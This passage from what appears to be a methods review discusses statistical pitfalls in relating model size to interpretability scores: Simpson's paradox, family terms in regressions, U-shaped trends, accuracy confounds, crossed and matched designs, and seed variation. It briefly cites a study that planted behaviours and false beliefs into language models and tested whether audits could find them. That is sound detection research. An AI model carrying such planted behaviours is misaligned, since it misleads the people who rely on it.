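| Family | Parameters (millions) | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.60 |
| A | 40 | 0.56 |
| B | 100 | 0.72 |
| B | 300 | 0.68 |

The score falls by 0.04 within each family as the networks grow, but a straight line fitted to all four networks rises by about 0.023 for every doubling of size. The line rises only because family B has both the larger networks and the higher scores. B might score higher because of its framework, training or data, but fitting one line to all the networks treats the whole difference as an effect of size.

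A trend in a whole data set can disappear or reverse within its subgroups, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a case among 54 networks trained to read house numbers. A classic complexity measure based on the size of the weights should, in theory, be lower for networks that do well on new images. Across all 54 networks, the better ones did tend to have lower values. But among networks of the same depth that differed only in training settings, the better ones tended to have higher values, with one group as a possible exception. Another measure, based on the shape of the distribution of the weight matrices' eigenvalues, showed the reverse pattern. Each measure therefore looked good or bad depending on whether networks of different depths were pooled.

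The test items can also change with model size. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether language models repeat an action after seeing it fail. Gumaan made the failing actions by altering correct ones according to fixed rules and tested every model on identical items, because using each model's own mistakes would have given the larger models rarer and harder items. An interpretability study that explains only each network's own errors has this problem, since the larger networks' errors may be on harder images.

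### A regression with a family term

One way to correct the pooled trend is to add a term for the family:

score = a + b·log₂(parameters) + c·F

F is 0 for family A and 1 for family B. The coefficient b is now the change per doubling within a family, and c is the gap between families at equal size. For the four invented networks, c is 0.19, and adding the family term reverses the sign of b, from +0.023 to −0.022.

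The estimate of c is tentative because family A ends at 40 million parameters and family B starts at 100 million, so the figure of 0.19 assumes that both trends continue through sizes nobody tested. The estimate also does not explain why B scores higher.

The formula assumes that size has the same effect in both families, which is often false. When Cedro and Chlebus gave some layers new random weights, the Feature Permutation heatmaps changed more for the large ResNet than the small one (0.934 against 0.762), but less for the large vision transformer than the small one (0.880 against 0.929). Fitting one slope to both families would hide this difference. *Baby Scale* (2026) studies language models trained on either what individual children hear or synthetic dialogues. It let the effect of the amount of training text differ between the two kinds of data, and the difference was significant in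 12 of its 16 regressions.

The equivalent for size is to add a term d·F·log₂(parameters), which gives each family its own slope. In the invented example, the slopes are −0.020 for A and −0.025 for B. But the formula now has four coefficients for four networks, so it fits them perfectly and leaves no way to estimate the error. Estimating the error requires more sizes or repeated training runs in at least one family.

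A family term cannot remove confounding within a family, because larger members often train for longer, on more data or with another version of the recipe. The regression Kalyvas and colleagues used for their per-doubling estimate also does not control for each model's accuracy on the task. Its 60 flip rates come from only ten models, so they contain less information about size than rates from 60 separate models would.

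### Narrow size ranges

Whether accuracy rises or falls with model size can depend on which sizes a study includes. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested older language models on questions containing a negation. Depending on the model family and the prompt, accuracy fell as size increased, fell and then rose, or rose throughout. The researchers suggest that the task requires both knowing the answer, which improves steadily with size, and understanding the negation, which stays poor at first and then improves quickly.

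An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a U-shape. Each question has two possible answers, and a model that misses the negation answers as if it weren't there. A small model that gets 60% of the plain questions right and handles 10% of the negations correctly scores 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%. A medium model with 80% on plain questions and the same 10% on negations scores 26%. A large model with 95% on both scores about 91%. Accuracy would therefore fall with size in a study of only the small and medium models but rise in a study of only the medium and large ones.

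A score for explanations may also measure several skills at once, as the flip rate of Kalyvas and colleagues does. That rate levels off among the larger models, so the trend across any two or three models depends on where they fall in the size range.

Kalyvas and colleagues also fitted a version of their regression that keeps the rate below 100%, in which each doubling of size roughly doubles the odds of a flip. Under this version, a model that flips 50% of its answers would reach about 67% after one doubling, 80% after two and 89% after three. This describes rates near 100% better than adding a fixed number of points per doubling, but it still assumes that the odds keep growing at the same rate.

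### Accuracy that rises with size

Larger networks are often more accurate, which can raise their average interpretability score even if their explanations are worse. For example, if heatmaps match human masks better when the network classifies the image correctly, a larger network can get a higher average score because it classifies more images correctly.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Score on images it gets right | Score on images it gets wrong | Average score |
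|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Larger | 90 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The larger network scores lower on both kinds of image but has the higher average, because far more of its images are of the first kind. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the two networks only on images that both get right, but these will mostly be the easier images, so researchers will learn little about the hard ones.

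In the study by Cedro and Chlebus, differences in accuracy are unlikely to matter much on the COVID-19 and pet images. All the networks had an AUC between 0.98 and 1.00 on those images, excluding the pretrained DenseNet that failed to finish training. On the pneumothorax images, the ResNet-50 trained from scratch had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the other three ResNets trained from scratch. Cedro and Chlebus therefore advise caution about that network's heatmaps.

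### Crossed designs and repeated training

A crossed design tests every combination of two factors. In this invented example, they are size and training data.

| Network | Easy data | Hard data |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Large | 0.68 | 0.60 |

A researcher who compared the small network on easy data with the large one on hard data would see the score drop from 0.70 to 0.60, and might attribute the drop to the network's size. The full table shows that the drop comes from the harder data, since size makes almost no difference on easy data and raises the score by 0.10 on hard data.

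The study by He and colleagues varied one factor at a time, so it needed six combinations of network and dataset instead of the twelve in a crossed design. Its results cannot show whether the four networks would have ranked the same way on MNIST, or whether ResNet50 would also have scored lowest on CIFAR-10.

Szablewski and colleagues tested combinations of training methods, behaviours and base models. For the preference for Italian food, the training methods ranked similarly on both base models in the oracle and steering tests, but for the false beliefs about cakes, the rankings differed substantially between the base models. If they had tested only one behaviour on one base model, they could not have known which pattern was typical.

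The main difficulty is the number of training runs. Three sizes, three datasets and three training methods make 27 combinations, and five seeds for each make 135 runs. That is feasible for a ResNet-18 but not for a large language model, so studies of language models mostly rely on the combinations developers have released.

Training only one seed per size is a poor way to save compute, because variation between seeds can hide a drop in the score. Suppose that in family A the score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042, which is larger than the 0.04 drop. With five seeds per size, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of about 0.019, so a drop of 0.04 would be about twice that. More test images cannot replace the repeated seeds, because they do not measure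 how much the score varies between training runs.

### Matched designs and what they remove

Researchers can also compare networks that perform equally well, by saving copies of each network throughout training and picking copies with the same test accuracy. Szablewski and colleagues similarly matched their models on how often a planted behaviour appeared.

Matching networks takes extra training runs and can introduce new differences. To match a large network to a small one, a researcher may have to stop training the large one early. The two then differ in training length as well as size, and a network's effective complexity can rise and fall during training. The large network may also be unlike any that people would use.

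Matching networks on accuracy can hide part of the effect of size on interpretability, because size may affect interpretability partly through accuracy. Suppose each doubling of size raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, each point raises the interpretability score by 0.01, and the doubling also lowers the score by 0.005 for other reasons. A doubling then raises the score by 0.015 overall, but appears to lower it by 0.005 in networks matched on accuracy. The first figure matters to someone deciding whether to replace a small network with a large one, while the second is more useful to someone studying why size matters. Researchers who have both kinds of data can report both figures.

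Matching also leaves the effect of the matched property untested. In Szablewski and colleagues' study, more frequent behaviours were generally easier to find, but frequency may not be the reason, because the comparison was between different behaviours. The researchers suggest training models with each behaviour at several frequencies to find out.

### Reporting effective complexity

Reporting effective complexity alongside parameter count would show whether the larger networks in a study had learned more complicated functions. If the 40-million-parameter network in family A had a lower effective complexity than the smaller one, its lower interpretability score would still be evidence about size, but it could not be evidence that more complex functions are harder to interpret.

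For large networks, the local learning coefficient is the most practical choice, and researchers should report its sampling settings and the spread of its estimates. If even this requires too much compute, they can still describe their finding as being about size rather than complexity in general.

### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* provides a ten-item checklist for reporting explanations. The items include the output being explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, and the results of at least one test of faithfulness or stability. The paper also recommends that, before concluding that two attribution methods disagree, researchers check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline, treat missing features the same way, and have small approximation errors.

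The checklist covers single attributions, so it does not ask for parameter counts or repeated training runs. A study of complexity also needs to report the four factors:

- Model framework: the kinds of layer, how they connect and the activation function, with separate results for each family.
- Model size: depth, width and total parameters, whether the total includes the embedding and output layers, the active parameters of any mixture-of-experts model, and the range of sizes within each family.
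- Optimisation process: the objective, any pretraining, the learning algorithm and hyperparameters, the length of training, how the researchers chose the saved copy, the number of seeds and the spread between them, and the accuracy of every network.
- Data complexity: the number of training examples, inputs and classes, at least one measure that uses the labels, the settings of any estimator, and, listed separately, the data used to produce and test the explanations.
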